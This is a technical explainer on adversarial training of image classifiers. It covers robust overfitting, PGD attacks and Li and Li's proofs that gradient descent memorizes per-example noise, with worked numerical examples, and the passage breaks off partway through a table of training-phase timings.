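# Why adversarial training memorizes its training examples: proofs from training dynamics and how they compare with experiments

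## Adversarial training and robust overfitting

A neural network that classifies photographs almost perfectly will often misclassify them if their pixels change by amounts too small to notice. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. Adversarial training, the usual defence, searches at every step for the small change to each training image that most damages the network's current performance, then trains the network on the altered images instead of the originals.

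*On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2025) reports results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. An adversarially trained network classifies more than 80% of unseen photographs correctly but only about 50% of them under attack, even when it withstands the attack on nearly all of its training photographs. A group of proofs traces this failure to memorization, in which the network fits the altered training images through accidental details of each one.

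### Margin, loss and gradient

The proofs deal with two classes, so the label y is either +1 or −1. The network f turns an input X into a single number f(X), and the sign of that number is the predicted class. The margin is the product y·f(X). A positive margin means a correct answer, a negative one a mistake, and its size measures how far the output would have to move before the answer changed. (Older work on linear classifiers uses the same word for the distance between an example and the decision boundary. The two are related, but the proofs work with the output.)

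Training lowers the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the margin. The slope of this loss is −ψ(z), with ψ(z) = 1/(1 + e^z), and the gradient with respect to the weights W is

−ψ(y·f(X)) · y · ∇_W f(X).

So ψ controls how strongly each example influences the weight updates. It is 0.88 at a margin of −2, 0.5 at a margin of 0, and about 0.018 at a margin of 4, where the example has almost stopped contributing.

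An attack raises ψ most for examples whose margins were already small. Suppose an attack lowers every margin by 1. An easy example goes from 4 to 3, and its ψ rises from 0.018 to 0.047. A harder one goes from 1 to 0, and its ψ rises from 0.27 to 0.5. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved a version of this for a linear classifier, under some conditions on the size of the attack. They also tested it on CIFAR-10, using the size of the prediction error as a stand-in for the gradient. As they trained against stronger attacks, the average error barely changed on the 10,000 easiest training images but grew a lot on the 10,000 hardest.

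### The attack

The definitions need a bound on the perturbation, because an attacker who could change an image without limit could turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog. The radius δ (ε in many papers) is the largest perturbation allowed. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no coordinate of the input may change by more than δ. Under the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change may not exceed δ, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

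The usual CIFAR-10 radii are 8/255 for ℓ∞, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, and 128/255 for ℓ2. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so changing all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 radius.

Finding the worst perturbation inside the radius exactly is hard for a deep network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which for ℓ∞ runs as follows:

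1. Start from a random point within δ of the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, not the weights.
3. Move every coordinate by a fixed small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip any coordinate that has strayed more than δ from its original value back to the limit, and return to step 2.

A common setting is ten steps of 2/255 inside a radius of 8/255. A coordinate that starts 3/255 above its original value and is pushed upward at every step goes to 5/255, then 7/255, then stops at 8/255.

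PGD became prominent largely through *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017). They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but the final losses for any one image were nearly the same. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. An attack that takes a single large step needs less computation, but at large radii, networks trained against it had no resistance to PGD.

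Still, robust error under PGD is best read as a lower bound, because PGD can miss adversarial examples. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 50.0% accuracy against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, instead uses AutoAttack, an ensemble of several attacks that gave lower robust accuracy than previously reported for almost all the models it was tested on.

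### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one optimization problem with another inside it:

minimize over W: (1/N) Σ_i max L(W; X′, y_i), where the maximum runs over all X′ within δ of X_i.

Here N is the number of training examples and L is the loss. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training. In practice the two alternate. PGD perturbs the current batch of images, gradient descent updates the weights on the perturbed batch, and PGD then attacks the next batch using the updated weights.

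Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions and an exact inner maximum, the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss, even though the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Common networks aren't smooth and PGD isn't exact, so for them the evidence comes from experiments, in which Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial training loss fall steadily.

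### Four error rates

Clean error is the share of unperturbed inputs that the network misclassifies. Robust error is the share of inputs for which some perturbation within the radius causes a mistake. Robust error is never lower than clean error, because leaving the input unchanged counts as a perturbation. Each can be measured on the training examples or on unseen test examples, which gives four numbers. The numbers below are invented, but real networks produce similar ones.

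| | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 0% | 15% |
| Robust error | 3% | 51% |

This network misclassifies 15% of test images without any perturbation and another 36% only when an attacker perturbs them. Its robust generalization gap, meaning robust test error minus robust training error, is 48 points, compared with 15 points for clean error.

The bottom-left entry makes the table puzzling. With a robust training error of 3%, the network has learned to resist attacks on its training images, but in a way that does not carry over to new images. If robust training error were also 50%, the natural explanation would be that the network is too small, or the attack too strong, for it to learn the task.

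### Two meanings of robust overfitting

The literature uses "robust overfitting" for two different things. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) introduced the term in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* to describe robust test error that falls and then rises while training error keeps falling. In one of their CIFAR-10 runs, robust test error rose from 43.2% to 51.4%. Lee and Chung (2026) use the term the same way in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*. Li and Li use it for the large robust generalization gap itself, whether or not robust test error was lower earlier in training.

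For example, two hypothetical networks both finish training with 2% robust training error and 50% robust test error. Network A's robust test error fell to 50% midway through training and stayed there, while network B's fell to 44% and then rose to 50%. Their final gaps between robust training and test error are identical, but only B overfitted in the strict sense of Rice and colleagues and would have gained from stopping early.

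A theorem about the end of training can therefore explain the gap without explaining the decline. Under Li and Li's main theorem, for example, clean test error and robust training error end close to zero, while robust test error ends at about one half or worse. This does not rule out a curve like A's.

The decline also depends on the perturbation radius. On CIFAR-10 it is severe at 8/255 and much milder at 2/255, according to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025). An explanation of the decline should also account for this difference.

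Catastrophic overfitting differs from robust overfitting. It happens when a network trains against a weak one-step attack and learns to resist only that attack. A stronger attack then fools the network even on its training examples, whereas robust overfitting is visible only on new examples.

### Memorization

A network memorizes a training example when it classifies that example correctly using details specific to it that don't help with others. One way to detect this is to train another network without the example and compare the results. Lee and colleagues adversarially trained one network on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and another without the 5,000 hardest. The first reached up to 100% robust accuracy on those 5,000 images and the second about 0%. When they left out the 5,000 easiest images instead, the network still did well on them.

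Memorization alone doesn't explain bad test results, because ordinary deep networks can fit their training sets completely while their test error usually keeps improving. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes robust overfitting to *excessive* memorization of one-hot labels, which assign full confidence to a single class, but this doesn't explain how the same memorization can leave clean accuracy unharmed. A toy example with made-up numbers shows one way this can happen.

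Suppose each input has an informative part, which is a single number equal to the label (+1 or −1), and a random part, which is 1,000 numbers, each set to +0.1 or −0.1 by a coin toss unrelated to the label. In a photograph, to use Li and Li's examples, the informative part might be a cat's whisker and the random part the background. There are 100 training examples. The attacker can shift only the informative number, by up to 0.9, and always shifts it against the label, which leaves 0.1 with the correct sign. The network is a weighted sum of the input's numbers, and all its weights start at zero.

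One small step of gradient descent raises the margin of a perturbed training example through both its informative part and its random part. The informative part raises the margin by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, in units of the step size times ψ, because 0.1 scales both the change in the weight and the effect of that change on the output. The random part raises it because the step adds a little of the example's own random numbers to the weights. Their squares sum to 1,000 × 0.1² = 10, which becomes 0.1 after averaging over 100 examples, so the random part raises the margin ten times as fast. Without the attack, the informative part would have contributed 1 × 1 = 1, more than the random part.

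Now let training run until the weight on the informative number reaches 3. By then the weights on the random part equal 0.3 times the sum of the 100 random parts, each multiplied by its label. The margins look like this, with typical fluctuations after the ± sign:

| Input | Margin from informative part | Margin from random part | Share misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example, perturbed | 0.3 | 3 ± 0.9 | almost none |
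| New example, clean | 3 | 0 ± 0.9 | about 0.1% |
| New example, perturbed | 0.3 | 0 ± 0.9 | about 38% |

A perturbed training example has a total margin of about 3.3, at which ψ is below 0.04, so learning has nearly stopped. Almost all of that margin comes from random numbers that a new example doesn't share. The new example is still classified correctly without a perturbation, because the network learned something about the informative part. Once the attacker shrinks that part, what the network retains from memorizing 100 examples is large enough to outweigh it.

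The result would reverse with 10,000 training examples instead of 100, because the random part would add only 0.001 per step and the informative part would outweigh it. The toy model is also linear, and its attacker never changes the random part, though a real attacker could.

### Why the proofs follow training

Before training, the weights are random and independent of the training examples, so the network does as badly on those examples as on new ones, and the robust generalization gap is zero apart from chance. Li and Li therefore study the learning process, since the gap must come from the updates.

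Much earlier theory instead concerns what any method could achieve. Some results show that robust classification needs more training data than ordinary classification, and others show that it can need a much larger network. Li and Li also prove a result about network size. They describe a classifier that returns the stored label for any input within δ of a training example and otherwise uses an ordinary, non-robust classifier. If the two classes lie more than 2δ apart, no input is within δ of training examples from both. This classifier has essentially no robust training error, low clean test error and high robust test error, which is the pattern in the table of four errors. A network can approximate it using a number of extra parameters roughly proportional to the number of training examples times the input dimension, while a truly robust classifier may, in the worst case, need exponentially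 many parameters in the dimension.

Memorization therefore needs fewer parameters, but parameter count doesn't determine which solution gradient descent finds. Gradient descent starts from random weights and takes small steps that reduce the loss, and the solution it reaches depends on which parts of the input increase the margins fastest during training. Analyzing these dynamics is even more necessary for explaining the decline in robust test accuracy that Rice and colleagues observed than for explaining the gap between robust training and test accuracy, because showing that robust test error rises requires comparing the network at two times.

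## The data, network and attack assumed in the main proof

The main proof first appeared in Li and Li (2023), *Why Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting Both Happen in Adversarial Training*, and they published a revised version at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. Both versions study an artificial learning problem that is simple enough to calculate how gradient descent changes the weights. This simplicity depends on assumptions about the data, the network and the attack, some of which are very different from what happens when networks are trained on photographs with PGD.

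### The data

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input X that consists of P patches. Each patch is a vector of d numbers, so the input has D = P·d numbers.

Exactly one patch in each input is the signal patch. It equals αy·w*, where w* is a fixed unit vector and α is the signal strength. The signal patch is therefore +α·w* in every positive example and −α·w* in every negative one, but its position can vary between inputs.

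All the other patches are noise patches. Each is drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ_p in every direction perpendicular to w* and has no component along w*. A noise patch therefore carries no information about the label.

Two independent noise patches are nearly perpendicular when d is large. Their inner product is typically about 1/√d of the squared length of either one, or 1% for d = 10,000. A weight change that fits the noise of one training example therefore hardly affects the network's output on any other example, which makes memorization possible in the model.

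*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) defends patch data of this kind as a simplified model of image classification. A convolutional network with small filters looks at one small region at a time. The features a person would notice, such as a cat's ears or an elephant's nose, fill only a few of those regions, and most of the rest look like random texture. This seems partly fair, but real backgrounds often carry information about the label (ships tend to appear on water), and no two cats have identical ears. The paper's own data also has two kinds of feature, robust ones that survive an attack and non-robust ones that help only on clean inputs. Li and Li's data has a single feature, and the result depends on how much of it the attacker removes.

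### The network

The network has m filters, w_1 to w_m, each with d weights. It takes the inner product of every filter with every patch, applies an activation function to each result, and sums the outputs. Gradient descent changes only the filters.

In the 2025 version the activation is ReLU^q, which gives z^q when the response z is positive and 0 when it is negative. A single filter of this type ignores negative responses, so the network uses filters in pairs with opposite weights, w and −w. One member of the pair adds its activation to the output and the other subtracts it. When q is odd, the pair as a whole computes

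ReLU(z)^q − ReLU(−z)^q = z^q.

With q = 3 and z = −2, for instance, the left side is 0 − 2³ = −8, which is also (−2)³. An even q would break the identity, because (−2)² is +4 while the pair gives −4. Tying the weights in this way leaves only one free filter per pair, and the output becomes a plain sum of powers:

f(X) = Σ_r Σ_j ⟨w_r, X[j]⟩^q,

where r runs over the m filters, j over the patches, and ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product. The 2023 version simply starts from the cube. The detailed proof in the later version also takes q = 3 and leaves other values as an extension.

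Li and Li chose a non-linear activation because linear models can generalize robustly after adversarial training in certain settings, and so cannot explain what happens in practice. But a linear model can also show a large robust generalization gap, as the toy example with 100 training examples did, which weakens this reason. The cubic activation matters more because it amplifies the effect of the attack. Shrinking the signal patch to a tenth of its length reduces a linear network's response to the patch to a tenth, and a cubic network's to a thousandth.

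### The loss and the signal-only attack

Training minimizes a mixture of two logistic losses, averaged over the N training examples:

(1 − λ)·log(1 + e^(−y·f(X))) + λ·log(1 + e^(−y·f(X_adv))).

X_adv is the perturbed copy of X. Li and Li derive this formula by adding λ times the increase in loss caused by the attack to the ordinary loss. Setting λ = 1 would give the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, but the assumptions exclude that case. The proof holds 1 − λ constant as d grows, so clean examples keep a fixed weight in the loss.

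The attack works as follows:

1. Take the linear classifier g(X) = ⟨w*, X[signal patch]⟩, which reads off the signal directly. Its value on any clean input is αy.
2. Compute the gradient of g with respect to the input. It equals w* in the signal patch and zero in every noise patch.
3. Subtract δy·w* from the signal patch, which moves the input a distance δ towards the other class.

The signal patch is now (α − δ)y·w*. It still points in the correct direction, but its strength has fallen from α to the residual signal α − δ. The noise patches are unchanged.

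Unlike PGD, this attack does not use the network's weights, so the perturbed copy of each training example stays the same throughout training. This removes the inner maximization and reduces adversarial training to gradient descent on N fixed clean examples and N fixed faded ones. Constructing the attack also requires knowing w* and the position of the signal patch, which no real attacker knows.

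Li and Li justify the substitution by transferability, the observation that adversarial examples made for one classifier often fool another. They argue that once the network classifies clean data reasonably well, its decision boundary must be strongly correlated with that of g. This is convincing for a network that relies on the signal, but one that has begun to rely on noise patches has a second weakness that g doesn't share.

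### The parameter choices

The theorem holds when d is large and the other quantities depend on d. In the table, polylog(d) means some power of log d, and poly(d) means some power of d. The last column gives each quantity's size at d = 10,000, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Quantity | Choice | What it does | d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | d^0.249 · polylog(d) | Makes the signal patch longer than a noise patch | 9.9 |
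| σ_p | d^(−0.509) | Gives each noise patch a length close to 1 | 0.0092 |
| δ | α(1 − 1/(√d · polylog(d))) | Lets the attacker remove almost the whole signal | 9.8 |
| σ_0 | polylog(d)/√d | Spread of the random starting weights, small enough that the network's first outputs are close to zero | 0.01 |
| m | polylog(d) | Provides enough filters that at least one almost certainly starts with a positive response to w* | – |
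| λ | at least 1/poly(d), below 1 | Sets the weight of the perturbed examples in the loss | – |

The number of patches P is also polylog(d), and the number of training examples N is poly(d). The figures in the last column are only a rough guide, since log 10,000 is about 9 and powers of it are not small. (The abstract of the 2025 version gives the width of the network as O(ND). As an upper bound that covers polylog(d) filters, though it suggests a much larger network.)

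The choice of attack radius matters most. At d = 10,000, the attack cuts the signal from 9.9 to about 0.1, while a noise patch keeps its length of 0.92, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls from about 11 to about 0.11. The contrast grows with d, since the clean ratio grows like d^0.258 and the attacked ratio shrinks like d^(−0.242).

This attack is much harsher than the usual one on CIFAR-10, where a change of 8/255 per colour value leaves a cat easily recognizable to a person. The attack in the model is more like fading the cat's whiskers to 1% of their contrast and leaving the background alone. One can read the model as describing faint features, whose strength is only just above the attacker's radius. Most photographs presumably also contain stronger features.

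Including clean examples in the loss offsets the harshness of the attack during training. Under the cubic activation, the signal's pull on the weights is proportional to the cube of its strength, so at d = 10,000 a clean example pulls a million times harder along w* than its perturbed copy, if ψ is the same for both. Even with λ = 0.9, when clean examples have only a tenth of the weight in the loss, they supply nearly all of the early pull towards the true feature.

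### The margins of clean and attacked inputs

The proof follows two projections of the weights. The signal component of filter r is u_r = ⟨w_r, w*⟩. The noise component of filter r on noise patch j of training example i is v_(i,j,r) = y_i·⟨w_r, X_i[j]⟩, and it is positive when the filter's response pushes the output towards the correct label. Allen-Zhu and Li's work on feature purification had earlier analysed adversarial training in this style. Adding up the powers gives one number for the network and one for each input:

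- U = Σ_r ⟨w_r, w*⟩^q, which measures how well the network has learned the signal.
- V = y·Σ_r Σ_j ⟨w_r, X[j]⟩^q, with j running over the noise patches only, which measures how much the noise in that particular input helps.

The margin of a clean input follows in two steps. The signal patch is αy·w*, so it contributes y·Σ_r (αy·u_r)^q. For odd q, y^q equals y, and y·y = 1, so this is α^q·U. The noise patches contribute V by definition. The attack changes α to α − δ and nothing else. Therefore

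- clean margin = α^q·U + V,
- attacked margin = (α − δ)^q·U + V.

A network can reach a positive margin by learning the signal, which makes U large and V negligible, or by fitting the noise without learning the signal, which makes V large and U negligible. Only learning the signal helps on new inputs. For an input that the network has not trained on, each noise patch is as likely to occur as its negative, and reversing all of them turns V into −V, so V is equally likely to be positive or negative.

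A small example illustrates both formulas. Let q = 3, with one filter, one noise patch and three numbers in each patch. Take w* = (1, 0, 0), α = 2 and δ = 1.8, so the residual signal is 0.2. Suppose training has produced the filter w = (0.6, 0.5, −0.4). Then U = 0.6³ = 0.216.

A training example with label −1 has the signal patch (−2, 0, 0) and the noise patch (0, −1.2, 1.0). The filter's response to the noise patch is −0.6 − 0.4 = −1. Its cube is −1, and multiplying by the label gives V = 1. A new example has the same label and signal patch but the noise patch (0, 1.2, 1.0). The filter's response to this noise patch is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so V = −0.008.

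| Input | Signal part | V | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example, clean | 8 × 0.216 = 1.728 | 1 | 2.728 |
| Training example, attacked | 0.008 × 0.216 = 0.002 | 1 | 1.002 |
| New example, clean | 1.728 | −0.008 | 1.720 |
| New example, attacked | 0.002 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

The noise patches of the two examples have the same length and differ in the sign of one number. The filter lines up well with the first and badly with the second, so its response to the first is five times as large, and the cube of that response is 125 times as large. On clean inputs the difference hardly matters because the signal part dominates, but the attack makes the signal part so small that even a V of −0.008 outweighs it. If the new example's noise patch had been (0, −1.2, −1.0), V would have been +0.008 and the network would have classified the attacked input correctly.

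With the same filter and a radius of 1 instead of 1.8, the signal part after the attack would be 0.216 and the new example would survive easily. (Training against the smaller radius would have produced a different filter, so this isolates only one of the effects of the radius.)

The formulas also show that the network can represent a classifier that withstands the signal-only attack on every input. If every filter were a positive multiple of w*, then U would be positive and V zero for all inputs, so the attacked margin (α − δ)^q·U would always be positive. The proof therefore has to show that gradient descent does not reach such a classifier.

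Lee and Chung later built on the same data layout, in which each input has one signal patch among noise patches, and added training examples whose feature the network cannot learn. In their theorem, a filter reaches a signal component of order 1/α, the size at which its response to a clean signal patch is about 1.

### What the full ℓ2 ball would change

The signal-only attack uses the whole budget δ on one patch. An attacker who could use any perturbation of length δ could do more damage to a network that has memorized noise. For example, when d = 10,000 and an input has one noise patch, of length 0.92, replacing that patch by its negative takes a change of length 1.84. Perpendicular changes combine as the sides of a right triangle, so the attacker still has about 9.6 of the original 9.8 left for changing the signal. On a training example that the network classifies through its noise, this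 attack turns V into −V and leaves almost no signal to compensate.

Noise memorization in this regime therefore protects a training example only against attacks that do not perturb the noise. The theorem's "robust training error" must be understood as error under these attacks only. They differ significantly from PGD, which would find the noise patch through the gradient.

Allowing attacks anywhere in the full ball causes a second difficulty if the position of the signal patch varies. Consider a positive example with its signal in the first patch and a negative example with its signal in the second. They are about 1.41α apart, so the point halfway between them is about 0.71α from each, well within the attack radius of both. A classifier can give that point only one label, so an attack would succeed on at least one of the two examples. Some robust error would therefore be unavoidable, and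 high robust test error would need no explanation from training. Restricting the attack to the signal patch removes this problem as well as simplifying the calculations.

### Local memorization and how it compares

The patch model is one half of Li and Li's account. The other half is the classifier described earlier that returns a stored label near each training example. Written as a formula, with f_clean for the ordinary non-robust classifier, it is

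f_S(X) = f_clean(X) + Σ_i (y_i − f_clean(X)) · 1[‖X − X_i‖ ≤ δ],

where the last factor is 1 inside the ball of radius δ around training example i and 0 outside it. Inside the ball around X_i the f_clean terms cancel, which leaves y_i. Li and Li conjectured in 2023 that adversarially trained networks converge to something similar.

A ReLU network can approximate f_S by computing the squared distance from X to each X_i, turning that distance into a ramp that is 1 inside the ball around X_i and falls to 0 a little way outside it, and multiplying the ramp by the correction y_i − f_clean(X). This takes about D parameters for each training example, which accounts for the roughly N·D extra parameters mentioned earlier.

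They also looked for the balls in trained networks, using a LeNet on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) with a training radius of 0.1 and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255. They searched for the steepest slope of the loss within a given distance of each training image. The loss was flat inside the training radius and very steep beyond it. That alone is weak evidence for memorization, since adversarial training penalizes steepness only inside the radius, and a network that had learned robust features might show the same pattern. The change during training is stronger evidence. As training went on, the steepest slope inside the radius fell on the training images of both datasets but rose on CIFAR-10 test images.

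In the patch model, α^q·U corresponds to f_clean, and V for a training example corresponds to the stored label. Both classifiers have one component that works on all clean inputs and another that takes over when the attacker has weakened the first, but they differ in where the second applies. The ball classifier reverts to f_clean at distance δ in every direction. In the worked example, V stays at 1 however far the signal moves, so the training input keeps its correct label until the attacker has moved the signal by about 3.7, twice the radius of 1.8. For the values at d = 10,000, the input is vulnerable in the noise direction, where a change of 1.84 out of a budget of 9.8 reverses V.

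The network also memorizes the noise patch separately from the rest of the input. If the training example's noise patch (0, −1.2, 1.0) were copied into a new example with label +1, it would contribute −1 to that example's margin. The network would still classify the clean example correctly, because the signal contributes 1.728, but the signal-only attack would reduce the margin to about −0.998, and the network would confidently misclassify it. The copied patch does not affect the ball classifier this way, because the new example's signal is on the opposite side, which puts it far outside the ball.

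The patch model also stores examples differently from the ball classifier, which needs a separate block of the network for each training example. In the patch model, all N examples share the same m filters. Each example adds a multiple of its own noise patches to the weights, and the stored examples interfere little with one another because the patches are nearly perpendicular.

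## How training proceeds: the signal first, then each example's noise

Li and Li's main theorem quantifies how much of the signal, and how much of each training example's noise, gradient descent learns. For the cubic activation (q = 3), after polynomially many steps, the signal measure U is of order 1/α³, and V_i, the margin that example i gets from its own noise patches, is of order 1 for every i. Since α³·U is then of order 1, the signal gives a clean input a margin of order 1 but gives an attacked input almost none.

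The proof divides training into three phases, with the signal growing early and the noise much later. Most of its steps follow a template from *Towards understanding how momentum improves generalization in deep learning* (Jelassi and Li, 2022), which studies training without an attacker on patch data where a small fraction of the examples carry a very faint signal. In Li and Li's version, the attacked copies replace the faint-signal examples.

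### The gradient and its two projections

Let ψ_i be the value of ψ at the clean margin of example i, ψ′_i its value at the attacked margin, and X′_i the attacked copy. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η adds the following to filter w_r:

(3η/N) · Σ_i Σ_j y_i · [ (1 − λ)·ψ_i·⟨w_r, X_i[j]⟩²·X_i[j] + λ·ψ′_i·⟨w_r, X′_i[j]⟩²·X′_i[j] ].

The 3 and the squares come from differentiating a cube. Each patch moves the filter towards itself, or away from itself if the label is −1. The size of this move is proportional to the square of the filter's current response to the patch, so a filter that responds weakly to a patch learns little from it.

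The signal patch of a clean example is αy_i·w*. The filter's response to it is αy_i·u_r, whose square is α²u_r², and multiplying by y_i and by the patch itself gives α³u_r²·w*. The label has cancelled, so positive and negative examples all pull in the same direction. Noise patches are perpendicular to w* and contribute nothing along it. Projecting the step on w* therefore gives the first recursion:

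u_r ← u_r + 3η·u_r² · [ (1 − λ)·α³·(average of ψ_i) + λ·(α − δ)³·(average of ψ′_i) ].

For the second recursion, project the same step on one noise patch X_i[j] and multiply by the label. The signal patches drop out, and the patch's own pull is proportional to its squared length, which is about σ_p²·d:

v_(i,j,r) ← v_(i,j,r) + (3η/N)·σ_p²d·v_(i,j,r)² · [ (1 − λ)·ψ_i + λ·ψ′_i ] + interference.

In both recursions, the growth is proportional to the square of the current value, but the growth of example i's noise component keeps a factor of 1/N because only example i contributes to it. All N examples contribute to the growth of the signal component, so dividing by N gives an average.

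The interference comes from the other noise patches, which are nearly but not exactly perpendicular to X_i[j]. Li and Li bound its total effect over training at about P·σ_p²·√d/α, ignoring logarithmic factors. With two patches and the parameter choices at d = 10,000, the bound is about 0.0017. A noise component typically starts at a size of σ_0·σ_p·√d, about 0.0092, so interference can shift this starting value a little but can't outweigh it.

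### Growth proportional to the square

In simplified form, each recursion is z ← z + A·z² for some small rate A. Li and Li analyse it with the tensor power method, which Allen-Zhu and Li stated in general form in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (2020).

Here are three filters with A = 0.01 and different starting values:

| Step | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 |
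|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.080 | −0.100 |
| 250 | 0.133 | 0.100 | −0.080 |
| 500 | 0.200 | 0.133 | −0.067 |
| 750 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.057 |
| 900 | 0.98 | 0.28 | −0.053 |
| 950 | 1.9 | 0.33 | −0.051 |

Filter 1 takes about 500 steps to double for the first time, 250 for the second doubling and 125 for the third. It stays below 0.25 for more than half of the 900 steps, then grows rapidly. Filter 2 started only 20% lower, but by step 950 it is almost six times smaller. If growth were proportional to z instead of z², both filters would grow by the same percentage at every step, and the ratio between them would stay constant. Filter 3 starts with the wrong sign, and its increments are always positive but shrink as it approaches zero, so it never crosses zero.

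This pattern arises because each step changes z to z + A·z², which lowers 1/z by almost exactly A as long as A·z is small. So 1/z falls in a nearly straight line from 1/z_0, and z becomes large when that line nears zero, after about 1/(A·z_0) steps. For filter 1, this is 1/(0.01 × 0.1) = 1,000 steps. The estimate depends little on which value of z counts as large, since z takes about 900 steps to reach 1 and only about 50 more to reach 2.

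In the real recursions, A changes over time because ψ does, so the proof needs a version that works when A stays between a lower and an upper limit. Jelassi and Li prove one by counting doublings. While z is between 2ⁿ⁻¹·z_0 and 2ⁿ·z_0, every increment is at least A·(2ⁿ⁻¹·z_0)², so each doubling takes at most half as long as the one before, plus a few steps for overshooting. These times add up to at most 3/(A·z_0) plus a term that grows with the logarithm of the target. For filter 1 and a target of 1, the formula gives 3,032 steps, while the true figure is about 900. The bound still scales correctly with A and z_0, and the proof uses only that scaling.

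For a general power q, the increment is proportional to z^(q−1), and the wait becomes roughly 1/((q − 2)·A·z_0^(q−2)). A small starting value therefore lengthens the wait more when q is larger. With z_0 = 0.01, the factor 1/z_0^(q−2) is a hundred for the cube and a million for q = 5.

### Phase I: the clean examples teach the signal

At the start, every margin is close to zero and every ψ is close to one half, so the signal's rate is about (3η/2)·[(1 − λ)α³ + λ(α − δ)³]. At d = 10,000 and λ = 0.9, the first term in brackets is 97 and the second is 0.0009, so nearly all of the signal's initial growth comes from the clean copies.

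The starting value u_r is a random number of typical size σ_0, and the wait formula gives

T0 ≈ 1/(η·α³·σ_0).

The full expression also contains the factor 2/(3(1 − λ)), which Li and Li absorb into a constant because they hold λ fixed. Including this factor, T0 is about 690 steps when η = 0.001 and λ = 0.9. Roughly half the filters start with a negative signal component and behave like filter 3. The theorem requires at least one filter to start with a positive signal component, and with ten filters the chance that none does is 1 in 1,024.

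By the end of this phase, the signal component u of the filter that started highest has grown to about 1/α, or 0.1. The clean margin contains the term α³u³, which is now about 1, so ψ has fallen to about 0.27 and growth is slowing. If u doubled again, the margin would be 8 and ψ about 0.0003, so the cube that made the growth sudden also makes it stop abruptly.

### Phase II: the signal stalls

The signal component never stops growing completely, because ψ never reaches zero, but its growth becomes negligible in practice. With the numbers above and only the clean copies contributing, it takes about 2,700 steps to go from 1/α to 2/α, and then about 80 billion to go from 2/α to 3/α.

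Jelassi and Li give a rate for this. In their setting, the average ψ of the strong-signal examples falls at least as fast as 1/(η·α·t), where t counts the steps since T0, apart from a small term due to the faint examples. Li and Li use the same idea to bound a sum over training. After T0, each step raises the largest signal component by at least about η·α times the clean examples' weighted average ψ. If the component can only rise by about 1/α in total, the sum of those averages over all of training is at most about 1/(η·α²), which is around 10 for η = 0.001 and α = 9.9. The clean examples have weight 1 − λ = 0.1, so a step at full strength (ψ = ½) adds 0.05 to the sum. They therefore contribute at most the equivalent of about 200 such steps, even if training lasts for millions.

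The attacked copies, by contrast, get a margin of only (α − δ)³·u³ from the signal, about one millionth of the clean margin when d = 10,000, so their ψ is still one half. Their gradient along w* also increases the signal component, but the residual signal multiplies it by (α − δ)³, which is about 0.001. Starting from u = 1/α, the attacked copies' gradient alone would need around 7.5 million steps to make the signal component grow rapidly again.

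This stall depends on the optimizer. Gradient descent with momentum updates the weights with a running average of past gradients, and after phase I those past gradients still point strongly along w*. Jelassi and Li prove that in their setting, with momentum very close to 1, the signal component keeps growing until even the faint examples have a margin of order 1, while the noise components stay near their starting values. Their faint signal has strength d^(−0.251), the same as the signal left after Li and Li's attack. Jelassi and Li also found that momentum helped on CIFAR-10 when they made a tenth of the images harder by shuffling their colour channels. Accuracy on test images shuffled this way was 53.3% with momentum and 34.8% without.

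Li and Li's theorem covers only plain gradient descent, but image classifiers usually train with momentum. A typical momentum of 0.9 averages gradients over about ten steps, whereas a separate theorem on momentum assumes a value that averages over thousands of steps at d = 10,000. It is therefore unclear how much of the effect in that theorem would carry over to adversarial training in practice.

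### Phase III: each example's noise takes over

Noise components have been growing since the first step, but very slowly. With 20 training examples, a typical one rises by less than 0.1% during the whole of phase I. The starting value is σ_0·σ_p·√d and the rate is proportional to η·σ_p²·d/N, so the wait formula gives

T1 ≈ N/(η·σ_0·σ_p³·d^(3/2)).

At T1 the largest noise component of every training example reaches order 1, and the network has memorized the examples. The cube of this component adds a positive margin of order 1 to both the clean and the attacked copy, since the signal-only attack doesn't change the noise. ψ′_i then drops, and the attacked copies no longer contribute their small amount to the signal component's growth.

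The examples reach this point at different times. The timing for each example depends on the strongest initial response that any filter has to any of its noise patches. An example whose strongest initial response is twice another's reaches this point in about half the time.

Li and Li's formula for T1 omits λ, just as their formula for T0 omits 1 − λ. After phase I, only the attacked copies have a sizeable ψ, and their weight in the loss is λ, so the time needed is proportional to 1/λ. The omission matters little when λ is a constant like 0.9, but the assumptions also allow λ as small as an inverse power of d, and T1 would then be far longer than the formula gives.

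The table lists the waiting times for d = 10,000, N = 20, λ = 0.9 and η = 0.001. These times leave out logarithmic factors and the advantage of starting higher than average.

| What grows | Pushed by | Rate A | Starting value | Wait, 1/(A × start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal, from the start | Clean copies | 0.15 | 0.01 | 690 steps |
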